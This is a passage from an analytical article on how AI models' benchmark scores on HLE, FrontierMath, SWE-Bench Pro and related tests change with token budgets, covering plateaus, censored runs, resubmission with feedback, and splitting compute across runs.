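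TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both scored about 66% or 67% at their caps. If the blog post's 25% is a relative gain ending there, they would have started at about 53% and gained 13 points in one tenfold step, slightly more than FrontierMath. The post doesn't split the figure between the two benchmarks, so it's unclear whether SWE-Bench Pro was steep before it flattened or TerminalBench accounts for most of the gain.

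For HLE, a 22% relative increase ending at the study's average of 41.7% is a gain of about 7.5 points between 1 million and 5 million tokens, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in tokens. That leaves 4.4 points for the range from 64,000 to 1 million, or less than 4 per tenfold increase. HLE's curve would then get steeper as the budget grows, the opposite of the bend in *When Agents Slow Down*. This reconstruction is uncertain because AISI may have used a different set of models or only one feedback condition for the blog post.

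The ranking also changes when gains are measured relative to the starting score. Over the full window in the table, HLE rose from 29.8% to 41.7%, a relative increase of 40%, compared with 23% for FrontierMath. HLE gained about as much as FrontierMath in points, but about half as much per tenfold increase in tokens.

### Scores by effort setting

Results from 2026 at different reasoning-effort settings provide a check from outside the study. Extra reasoning mostly raised scores, with some clear exceptions. These results don't directly test the slopes of 6.3 and 11.7, because the detailed results are for other benchmarks.

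Humanity's Last Exam reports that accuracy on the benchmark peaked at a reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues chose that limit for each call. In their study, gains continued to 5 million tokens. The two findings are compatible because the peak applies to one stretch of reasoning before an answer, while the study's longer runs allowed many more calls and answers.

MindStudio, a software vendor, reports in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4 without reasoning. The model nearly saturates the tier with reasoning, so the gap would be about six of the private problems. The post is the only source for the 83%, and the two scores can't give a gain per token without token counts.

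More detailed results exist for other tests. Artificial Analysis gives Astra's scores at five settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores and costs at six settings on ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to work out interactive environments. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning by asking models to reconstruct sequences of six events, and it includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

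| Test and model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra | – | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra (standard scaffold) | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Cost of that ARC-AGI-3 run | $49,791 | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
| *CaveBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 59.5% | 67.0% | 73.0% | – | – |
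| Output tokens per answer | – | 520 | 1,266 | 3,330 | – | – |
| *CaveBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 14.0% | 20.5% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Output tokens per answer | – | 1,841 | 5,345 | 5,870 | – | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol behaves most like the models in the AISI study. Its score rises by 13.5 points while its output grows 6.4-fold, a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in output. The slope falls from 19 between low and medium to 14 between medium and high, so the returns are already shrinking. Its answers are only a few thousand tokens long, far below the usual HLE budget, so its steeper slope is consistent with HLE's 6.3.

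Astra's index scores also rise with diminishing returns, with nine of the 14 points gained between low and medium. These scores are weak evidence of gains on HLE. According to Artificial Analysis, HLE is one of ten tests in version 4.3.2 of the index, so it could have stayed flat while the others rose.

Moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from medium to high effort, by contrast, uses about 10% more tokens but lowers the share of correct sequences from 20.5% to 6.0%, or from 41 to 12 of the 200 questions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites similar drops on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The AISI study credits any correct submission, which hides such drops and may partly explain why its curves rise steadily while results across effort levels are uneven.

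Cost can be a poor horizontal axis for comparing effort settings. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score rises by 45 points between low and max effort while the cost of the run falls by about a third, so a plot of score against cost shows higher scores at lower costs. This may be because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and so rereads its notes less often. Astra also scores lower at low effort than with no reasoning.

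The scaffold affects scores here even more than the effort setting does. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests. Astra then scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, and almost all of the effect of effort disappeared.

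## Deciding whether a curve has flattened

The slopes in the last section are averages over a wide range of budgets, so they don't show whether a curve was still rising where the runs stopped. If the six models were still gaining on HLE at 5 million tokens, their final average of 41.7% is a lower bound on what they could reach under the study's rules. If they had stopped improving, it is close to their ceiling.

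### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the score gain over the last doubling of the token budget, divided by 0.301 because a doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. They count a curve as flattened if this slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase, which corresponds to a gain of less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. A model that went from 40.0% at 2.5 million tokens to 40.8% at 5 million would have a slope of 2.7 and count as rising. If it reached only 40.2%, the slope would be 0.7 and the curve would count as flat. They call the threshold a descriptive convention and make no claim about statistical significance.

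They applied this to every model separately, with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Last doubling (tokens) | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 5 to 10 million | All six |
| Cyber CTFs | 25 to 50 million | All ten |
| The Last Ones | 50 to 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 5 to 10 million | Most of the four newer models, but not Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 |
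| SWE-Bench Pro | 15 to 30 million | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, Opus 4.6 only with it |
| HLE | 2.5 to 5 million | Opus 4.6 in both conditions, Opus 4 only with feedback |
| HealthBench | 5 to 10 million | None |

On HLE, no curve flattened before the usual 64,000 tokens. Between that point and the cap, five of the six flattened without feedback and four of the six with it. Feedback raised the HLE scores a good deal but changed whether the curve flattened for only one model, Opus 4. On HealthBench, all six curves were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. The formula covers only the cap, and the study doesn't explain how it locates a plateau that began earlier.

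A curve can flatten at any level of performance. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview both flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

The HLE verdicts also cast doubt on the previous section's reconstruction of AISI's blog figures, in which HLE got steeper between 1 million and 5 million tokens. Nine of the twelve HLE curves gained less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. For the reconstruction to be right, the steep stretch would have to end abruptly before 2.5 million tokens or come mostly from Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. It seems more likely that the blog post used a different selection of runs.

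### How many late successes a verdict rests on

A curve on a right-or-wrong benchmark rises between half the cap and the cap only when a run produces its first correct answer in that range. Each FrontierMath curve has 60 runs, so one such late success adds 1.67 points. Dividing by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, more than five times the threshold. Each HLE curve has 500 runs, so one late success gives a slope of 0.7 and two give 1.3.

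| Benchmark | Runs per curve | Slope from one late success | Late successes needed to count as rising | Steepest slope compatible with no late success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 60 | 5.5 | 1 | 16 |
| Cyber CTFs | 355 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 430 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| HLE | 500 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 500 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The last column gives the slope at which the probability of seeing no late successes in n runs drops to 5%. The calculation treats runs as independent, each with the same chance p of a late success, so n runs produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. But five attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the true limits are wider.

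FrontierMath gives only weak evidence on whether a curve is still rising or has flattened. A curve can count as still rising because one run out of 60 succeeded in the last doubling of the budget, and it counts as flat if none did. A model with a true slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in budget would average about 0.9 successes in that doubling, and about 40% of the time it would have none and so count as flat. Opus 4 and GPT-5 had no successes in the last doubling, but their curves could still have been rising faster than the six-model average of 11.7 points per tenfold. The best argument that they did flatten is that they are the two oldest models, since random flattening would not favour the oldest. With two out of six, this could still be luck, and the pattern is weaker without feedback.

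The SWE-Bench Pro verdicts on which curves are still rising look like noise. Across all twelve curves, only 16 runs first succeeded between 16 million and 30 million tokens, which is almost exactly the last doubling. That averages 1.3 per curve, and a curve needs two to count as rising. If all twelve curves had the same true slope and the 16 successes fell among them at random, about five would count as rising, and at least six did. There is therefore no need to explain why Opus 4.5 rose only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

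The evidence for TerminalBench is stronger, since 65 runs, about five per curve, first succeeded between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens. The evidence that the HLE curves are flat is also fairly strong. Without feedback, the models gained 8.3 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. If those gains had been spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, about 6.6 runs per curve would have succeeded in the last doubling of tokens. Five of the six curves had one at most, so gains on the typical HLE curve did slow.

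The study publishes no intervals for these slopes, but bootstrapping over tasks would supply them. The evaluator draws 12 problems at random from the 12, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each problem drawn, and recalculates the curve and its slope. The evaluator repeats the whole procedure several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes. Whole problems are drawn instead of single runs because runs of the same problem are correlated.

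If all the late successes on a FrontierMath curve came from one problem, a resample would miss that problem with probability (11/12)¹², or 35%, and its slope would then be zero. The probability falls to 11% if the late successes came from two problems, and to 3% if they came from three. The 95% interval excludes zero only when they came from at least four problems, however many runs succeeded on each. The threshold is also four for HLE's 100 questions. Counting the tasks that produced the late successes would therefore give a reader most of the information in the interval.

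Bootstrapping fails when a curve has no late successes, because every resample then has a slope of zero and the interval has no width. The last column of the table is a better guide for those curves.

### Runs that end before their budget does

A flat right edge normally suggests that extra tokens had no effect, but it could also mean that hardly any runs were using them. McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each run ended. They label a run "repeated" if the repetition guard stopped it after the model had kept giving equivalent answers.

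| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated | No feedback: out of tokens | Feedback: solved | Feedback: repeated | Feedback: out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| HLE | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| HealthBench | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

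On an average HLE curve without feedback, fewer than ten of the 500 runs reached the 5-million-token cap. On FrontierMath, three or four of 60 did. Some of these runs had probably already submitted a correct answer, since runs without feedback continue after a success, and each run can raise the curve only once. Very few runs were therefore left that could raise the curves further. TerminalBench, where a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens, is also the benchmark where every model's score was still rising.

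Runs that fail because their tokens ran out are right-censored, but runs that the guard stopped are harder to classify. Without feedback, a model repeats itself when it is confident, whether it is right or wrong, so the 98% on HLE includes both finished successes and failures. With feedback, the model repeats an answer after learning that it is wrong, and 46% of HLE runs ended that way. This is better evidence that the model was stuck, but the guard still ended those runs, and McFadyen and colleagues note that it may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

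Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early, so they print the number still under observation beneath the survival curve. An evaluator can do the same by counting, at each budget, the runs that have neither succeeded nor stopped. Take two invented HLE curves with 500 runs each and one late success each, so both have a slope of 0.7 and count as flat. On the first, 300 unsolved runs were still going at 2.5 million tokens. A great deal of extra compute produced only one more answer, which is a plateau in the useful sense. On the second, only 10 unsolved runs were still going, and one of them succeeded. A 10% success rate per doubling is good, and the curve is flat because the protocol had already ended nearly all the other unsolved runs.

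The second curve gives little information about performance beyond 2.5 million tokens. If another 290 runs had continued and succeeded at the same 10% rate, the score would have risen by 5.8 points. But the guard stops runs that are repeating themselves without making progress, and those would probably have succeeded less often than the runs it left alone, so we can't conclude that the curve hides a large gain.

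Some researchers plot accuracy among the runs still going at each budget. Such curves often fall, and they can do so even when no answer changes. For example, if four runs are going and three have the right answer, accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct runs then finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, split the change in such a curve into the change in the same runs' answers and the change in the mix of runs. They tested six small open models on mathematics problems, forcing an answer every 512 tokens in a separate branch so that the original run could continue. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy among live runs fell 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Better answers from the runs that kept going raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but the loss of runs that finished early, most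 of them correct, lowered it by 16.8. For a 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell 4.4 points, with better answers adding 20.0 and the changing mix subtracting 24.4. The changing mix caused the decline in every setting where the curve fell.

The curves of McFadyen and colleagues avoid this trap because they keep every run in the denominator, including those that have ended.

### Limits that look like plateaus

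Turn caps are the simplest cause of a false plateau. A limit of 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to about 473,000 tokens, so a curve drawn under that limit would be almost perfectly flat from 1 million tokens onwards, regardless of the model's ability. Time limits have the same effect, and half of TerminalBench's tasks allow 15 minutes or less. McFadyen and colleagues removed turn and time limits on whole runs, but kept a 90-minute limit on each call to the model and reran every attempt that hit it. Smaller limits remain. A command that takes more than 180 seconds returns an error, and a FrontierMath answer that needs more than 30 seconds to compute is marked wrong at every budget.

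Readers of other evaluations often can't check for these limits. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 57 didn't report a turn cap, 47 didn't report a time limit and 57 didn't report a cost limit. Some of those evaluations may not have had such limits.

Poor context handling can also end a run. A model can only read a transcript up to a fixed length, called its context window. The smallest window among the six models was 200,000 tokens. If each call adds 4,000 tokens and nothing is removed, the transcript fills that window after 50 calls. Because the model rereads the transcript on every call, those calls use about 5.1 million tokens in total. Without summaries, the model with the smallest window would therefore stop at roughly HLE's cap and halfway to FrontierMath's. With bad summaries the run continues, but the model may lose track of what it has already tried, and the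 curve flattens more gradually.

A cap on each call is harder to spot because the overall budget can grow while the cap stays fixed. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to testing and running such models, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens on a set of 512 questions improved 197 answers and harmed none, because the smaller cap had cut answers off. On another set of 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and made one worse, and the average answer grew by only 2.9 tokens. Accuracy did plateau under this protocol, but that isn't evidence that more reasoning wouldn't help, because the model did almost no extra reasoning.

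### The peak near 16,000 tokens on HLE

The study capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call based on the finding that accuracy on HLE peaks there, but that finding is weaker than it sounds. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* groups models' responses by length, with each group covering lengths twice those of the one before. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of length up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, then fell for longer responses. The paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget isn't always better.

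But nobody had varied a budget, and models write more on questions they find hard. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on a set of puzzles fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, while the models' average answer lengths grew from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Token count and accuracy had a correlation of −0.58, which the researchers attributed mainly to difficulty.

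Zhou and colleagues found the same thing when they sorted their runs by length. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens. When they excluded runs that hit the token limit, the drop shrank to 2.4 points for the smaller DeepSeek model and 1.1 for the larger one. The limit had cut off many of the runs in the groups of very long responses.

So HLE's peak may mostly reflect which questions get long responses. This makes it easier to reconcile with curves that rise to millions of total tokens, but it also removes much of the reason for choosing 16,000 tokens per call as the limit. If some HLE questions need 40,000 tokens of uninterrupted reasoning, a model in the AISI study had to split that reasoning across three calls, and might have done worse as a result. Other evaluators allow more. According to the AISI survey, Moonshot AI let Kimi K2 Thinking use 48,000 tokens per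 step on HLE, and 96,000 in all. McFadyen and colleagues kept the limit at 16,000 throughout, so we can't tell from their data whether it contributed to the flattening of nine HLE curves. Running the same 100 questions with limits of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens per call would show whether it did.

### Genuine flattening and decline

Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to show this. In one, the question mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, and between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When irrelevant snippets of computer code replaced the mathematics, its accuracy fell to about 80%. On four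 standard sets of arithmetic problems, though, models kept their high accuracy as they reasoned for longer.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied reasoning length in two ways: by asking for a particular amount of reasoning, and by sampling five answers to each question and comparing them in order of length. Every length group then contains every question, so differences in difficulty can't produce a decline, as they can in HLE's length groups. Longer reasoning still may not cause the errors, because a model that gets confused on one attempt may write more as a result. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% in the comparison of sampled answers, but no such drop appeared when the model was asked for more reasoning.

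Unlike the AISI test, their rule for labelling a trend counts a change of more than 2 percentage points as a rise or a decline only if the confidence intervals at the two ends don't overlap. If they do overlap, a change of that size is "noisy". A trend is "flat" only if the change is under 2 points. Under a rule like this, most of the FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro verdicts would probably be "noisy".

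These are 2025 models on tasks designed to make them fail, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about today's models on expert questions. One of the models, Opus 4, is also in the AISI study, where its HLE curve was still rising at 5 million tokens with feedback. But cumulative curves can't fall, so a model that lost correct answers as it kept working would look flat in that study.

On ordinary mathematics, the loss from continuing past a correct answer seems to be small. Zhou and colleagues restarted the smaller DeepSeek model four times from each of 379 points where it had a correct answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. In 348 cases all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a rule that used the correct answers to stop every run at its best moment would have gained only about 2 points.

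*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that the return on extra reasoning flattens on questions that depend on recall, and can turn negative. This makes sense if a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. McFadyen and colleagues list this as one possible reason for HealthBench's early plateau, along with a poor fit between the scaffold and the test, and a grader that can't tell good answers from better ones. Their experiment doesn't separate the three.

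### The minimum sufficient budget

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, propose a different measure of flattening, the minimum sufficient budget. This is the smallest budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays at or above that level at every larger budget. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning limits between 256 and 4,096 tokens, and treated runs of up to 10,000 tokens as uncapped.

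| Test (200 problems each) | Uncapped accuracy | Minimum sufficient budget | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 74.0% | 256 | 256 to 512 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 62.5% | 256 | 256 to 4,096 |
| AIME, olympiad-level problems | 59.5% | None found | – |

The intervals come from bootstrapping. The interval for MATH-500 covers the whole range of token limits tested, so the headline figure of 256 tokens is weak evidence that nearly all of the model's reasoning is wasted.

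There are other reasons to distrust the figure of 256. The limit applied only to the model's reasoning before the answer, so it could keep working in the answer itself. The accuracy is also suspiciously low. Zhou and colleagues measured 77.5% for a compressed copy of the same model on 80 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Oladri and colleagues got only 62.5% on a sample from all levels, with a higher limit. They always took the model's most probable next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can lead to endless repetition. Repetition or a similar problem may have lowered accuracy at every budget and flattened the curve.

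On AIME, 43.5% of the runs did not finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens. Only 11.5% of these were correct, compared with 96.5% of the runs that finished. Oladri and colleagues think that the unfinished runs explain why no sufficient budget exists, and that more tokens would not help them. The first claim doesn't follow from the definition, because the unfinished runs also count towards the uncapped score and so lower the target. If no limit qualified, accuracy at 4,096 tokens must have been below about 57%, which is 95% of the uncapped score of 59.5%, and the model must have improved between 4,096 and 10,000 tokens. That fits the average length of the finished runs, about 4,100 tokens. On the second claim, the unfinished runs are right-censored, and the researchers concede that some might have finished with many more tokens.

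This measure doesn't work for HLE, because it needs an uncapped score and HLE has only a score at a cap. Suppose HLE's curve were a straight line with the average slope of 6.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, ending at 41.7% with 5 million tokens. It would reach 95% of its final score at about 2.3 million tokens, so that budget would count as sufficient even though the curve hadn't flattened. If someone raised the cap to 50 million and the line continued, the sufficient budget would move to about 21 million.

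## Finding where the late gains come from

In the AISI study, HLE and FrontierMath scores each rose about 12 points beyond their usual budgets. On HLE, almost all of the gain came from runs that submitted a wrong answer and later a right one. On FrontierMath, a large part came from runs that worked past a million tokens before submitting anything and then got it right the first time. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can use a correct first submission as it stands, even if it comes late.

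### Resubmissions and long first attempts

McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of runs whose first submission was right with the share that had any right submission. The first two columns below come from combining the published gains with the average scores at the cap.

| Benchmark | First submission | Any submission | Gain in points | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
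|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 24.4% | 41.7% | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.9% | 67.3% | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 35.9% | 50.1% | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 55.3% | 65.7% | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 56.1% | 62.5% | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Resubmission can explain only part of FrontierMath's late gain. Scores rose 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, or 84 runs out of 720. Resubmission added 6.4 points, or 46 runs, over the whole length of the runs. So in at least 38 of the 84 late successes, the first submission came after a million tokens and was correct. The number is higher if some of the 46 successful resubmissions came before then.

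HLE has no such limit, because resubmission added 17.3 points there, more than the late gain of 11.9 points. The models had no tools on HLE and each call allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a first answer almost certainly arrived before 64,000 total tokens. Nearly all the gain after that point must therefore come from later answers.

Resubmission also adds points within HLE's usual budget. The average score at 64,000 tokens was 29.8%, 5.4 points above the first-submission score of 24.4%. The published HLE evaluations in the AISI survey allowed only one submission, so their scores should be compared with the first-submission score.

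### What the word "wrong" adds

Oracle feedback raised the resubmission gain on HLE from 9.3 to 25.2 points. McFadyen and colleagues estimate, using a regression that compares runs on the same question, that feedback multiplied the odds of eventual success by about 2.2 on HLE and 1.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. They found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

For FrontierMath, the estimate is 0.97 with an interval from 0.70 to 1.33, so a modest benefit is still possible. The regression also gives weak evidence that feedback helps newer models more on this benchmark, though the interval for that difference just includes zero.

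The extra points on HLE depend less on the answer key than they seem to. Until a run produces its first correct answer, every submission gets the feedback "wrong". A scaffold without the key could send "wrong" after every submission and produce the same runs up to that point, and the cumulative curve ignores everything afterwards. So anyone could generate the answers behind the 25.2-point gain without the key, but they would need it to know which answer to keep.

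The gap between the two conditions therefore comes from how models react to different messages. A model often settles on an answer and repeats it when told only that the answer has been saved, whereas being told "wrong" gives it a reason to try another.

### Revision or elimination

A model that offers another answer might have found its mistake, or it might be trying the next candidate on its list. On the public HLE question about Jason's maternal great-grandfather, for example, a model told that its answer is wrong can offer the name from another version of the myth, having learned only that its previous answer was incorrect.

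An older experiment shows how large the effect of elimination can be. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review and revise their answers up to twice, and in one version used the answer key to stop once an answer was right. With that version, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question. But a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would find the right one within two retries half the time. Correcting half of the 24.2% it got wrong would alone raise its score to 87.9%.

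When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its score fell to 41.8%. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number and there are no options to eliminate, using the answer key to decide when to revise still raised its score from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, the score slipped to 74.7%. These results are for 2023 models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a later benchmark of self-correction methods, found gains on complex reasoning tasks but little extra benefit for reasoning models.

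The HLE data suggest that feedback helps more by eliminating wrong answers than by leading models to their mistakes. With feedback, about 24% of first submissions were right. The next twelve submissions added about 23 points, or roughly a 3% chance of success per retry, and somewhat more if we account for runs that had already stopped. Successful runs with feedback also took about 38% more submissions to reach their first correct answer than successful runs without it. If being told "wrong" usually led a model to its mistake, we would expect fewer. But feedback also prolongs runs that would otherwise have stopped, and their late successes raise the average, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

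A fairer test compares retries after feedback with the same number of fresh attempts. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this on several benchmarks, including CLBench DKR, which tests domain reasoning and grades long answers against a list of requirements. On this benchmark, the paper counts how many of the requirements that a model failed on its first attempt were met by its best later attempt, pooling five models with 30 tasks each.

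| What the model sees before each new attempt | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Only the task (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that hasn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that has seen them | 73.8% |

On this test, telling a model only that its answer was wrong helped no more than having it start again. In coding, the benefit of such feedback depended on the model. With bare failure messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher than with independent attempts, apparently because it could work out why its code had failed. Two weaker models gained at most 3.3 points.

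HLE falls somewhere between these tests. It is more like domain reasoning in that the models tested couldn't run anything to find their mistakes. But its answers are short, so ruling one out can narrow the remaining possibilities, which it can't do for a long answer with many requirements.

Several experiments on HLE itself would help to separate revision from elimination:

- Ask the model once for its 13 most likely answers. If that list contains the right one about as often as 13 submissions with feedback do, elimination is enough to explain the gain.
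- Sort the questions by how many plausible answers they have. Elimination should help most where the answer is one of a few names or small numbers.
- Keep the earlier answer in the transcript and vary only whether the transcript marks it as wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses this design for small models that call tools. It measures how much less likely a model is to repeat a failed action once the failure is on record, and splits that into the effect of having the action in the transcript at all and the effect of the failure mark. The first can work against the second, since models tend to copy what is already in front of them.

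### One long run or ten short ones

The gains so far come from spending more compute on a single run. Evaluators can also spread compute over k independent runs and report pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one run solves. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems twice, once in the web app and once on Epoch AI's usual scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total. Its average score was 12.5% and its pass@2 was 17%.

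In McFadyen and colleagues' comparison, the separate runs share one fixed budget. On HLE, 5 million tokens can be split into one run of 5 million, two of 2.5 million, five of 1 million or ten of 500,000.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one | Tokens per run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 | 22,000 |
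| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 | 2,300 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million | 0.5 to 1 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million | about 1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million | 2.3 to 3 million |

On HLE, splitting the token budget across several runs starts to help once each run has enough tokens for about one full stretch of reasoning and an answer. On FrontierMath, each run needs about a million tokens before splitting helps, which is Epoch AI's standard budget for a whole attempt.

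On FrontierMath, splitting the budget across ten runs raised the score by only 2.8 points, or two of the 72 model-problem pairs (six models on twelve problems). Splitting lowered the score for three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). That can happen when a problem takes, say, 3 million tokens, because a single run of 10 million can solve it but runs of 1 million are too short. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting, though with six models each of these trends is only suggestive.

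Separate runs still help on FrontierMath if they are added to the usual budget. A single run of 1 million tokens scored 50.8% on average. Making that run ten times longer added 11.7 points, while adding nine more 1-million-token runs added 14.5. Epoch AI found a similar benefit on Tier 4, where ten runs of GPT-5.4 had a pass@10 of 38%, the same score as a single run of GPT-5.4 Pro.

But more runs don't solve every problem. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reports running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen problems that the model had failed in every earlier run. It solved none of them.

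There are two reasons to treat HLE's 18.9-point advantage with caution. The study compares equal allowances, but HLE runs seldom used all of theirs, because most ended early when the model repeated itself or found the answer. Ten short runs may therefore have used much more compute in total than the one long run they replaced. The estimate also pools five runs with feedback and five without for each question, so it doesn't show what ten runs without feedback would score.

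A short run can also contain several guesses. In a sample of HLE runs that McFadyen and colleagues regraded, the average run contained about ten submissions. Ten runs could contain up to a hundred answers, or a little fewer after each run is cut to 500,000 tokens, and pass@10 gives credit if any one of them is right.

### Why the benchmarks respond differently

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a model can use it for extended search, revision, tool use or checking its own work. In FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the model can write and run code in a workspace that lasts through the run. Splitting the budget helped least on these three benchmarks, as one would expect if a fresh run has to redo all the work of the previous one.

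A workspace would also explain why FrontierMath gains so little from resubmission. For example, on the problem about p-adic continuity, a model can test a candidate prime on the first few thousand terms of the sequence before submitting an answer. Code may also compensate for imprecision. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) described OpenAI's o3-mini as strong in mathematical knowledge but lacking precision.

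The workspace can't be the whole explanation. SWE-Bench Pro has one too, yet its scores barely rose with longer runs, though feedback still helped. McFadyen and colleagues never ran the same benchmark with and without tools, so we can't separate the effect of the workspace from that of the subject. Running FrontierMath without Python, and HLE's calculation questions with it, would test this directly.

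Short answers are a less convincing explanation of why HLE would reward repeated guessing, because FrontierMath's answers are short too, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The number of plausible answers probably matters more. Ruling out one answer helps much more when the candidates are five mythological figures than when they are a million integers. FrontierMath's 1% limit on lucky guesses should keep out most problems with only a few plausible answers.

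Some questions may also depend on a fact that the model either knows or doesn't. The models tested on HLE had no web search, and on average about 39% of the questions remained unsolved after all ten runs. Missing facts plausibly explain some of these failures, but the data don't show whether the model lacked a fact or the reasoning was too hard for it.

Knowledge can also determine whether a model solves a FrontierMath problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that shortened much of the intended work. Giving models the missing fact or a search tool on the HLE questions they never solve would show how many of those questions test recall.

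These explanations can all be partly true. Most plausibly, HLE contains many questions where the model has partial knowledge of the answer and can list candidates, while FrontierMath mostly contains problems where it has to work the answer out.

### HealthBench, where resubmission helps and longer runs don't

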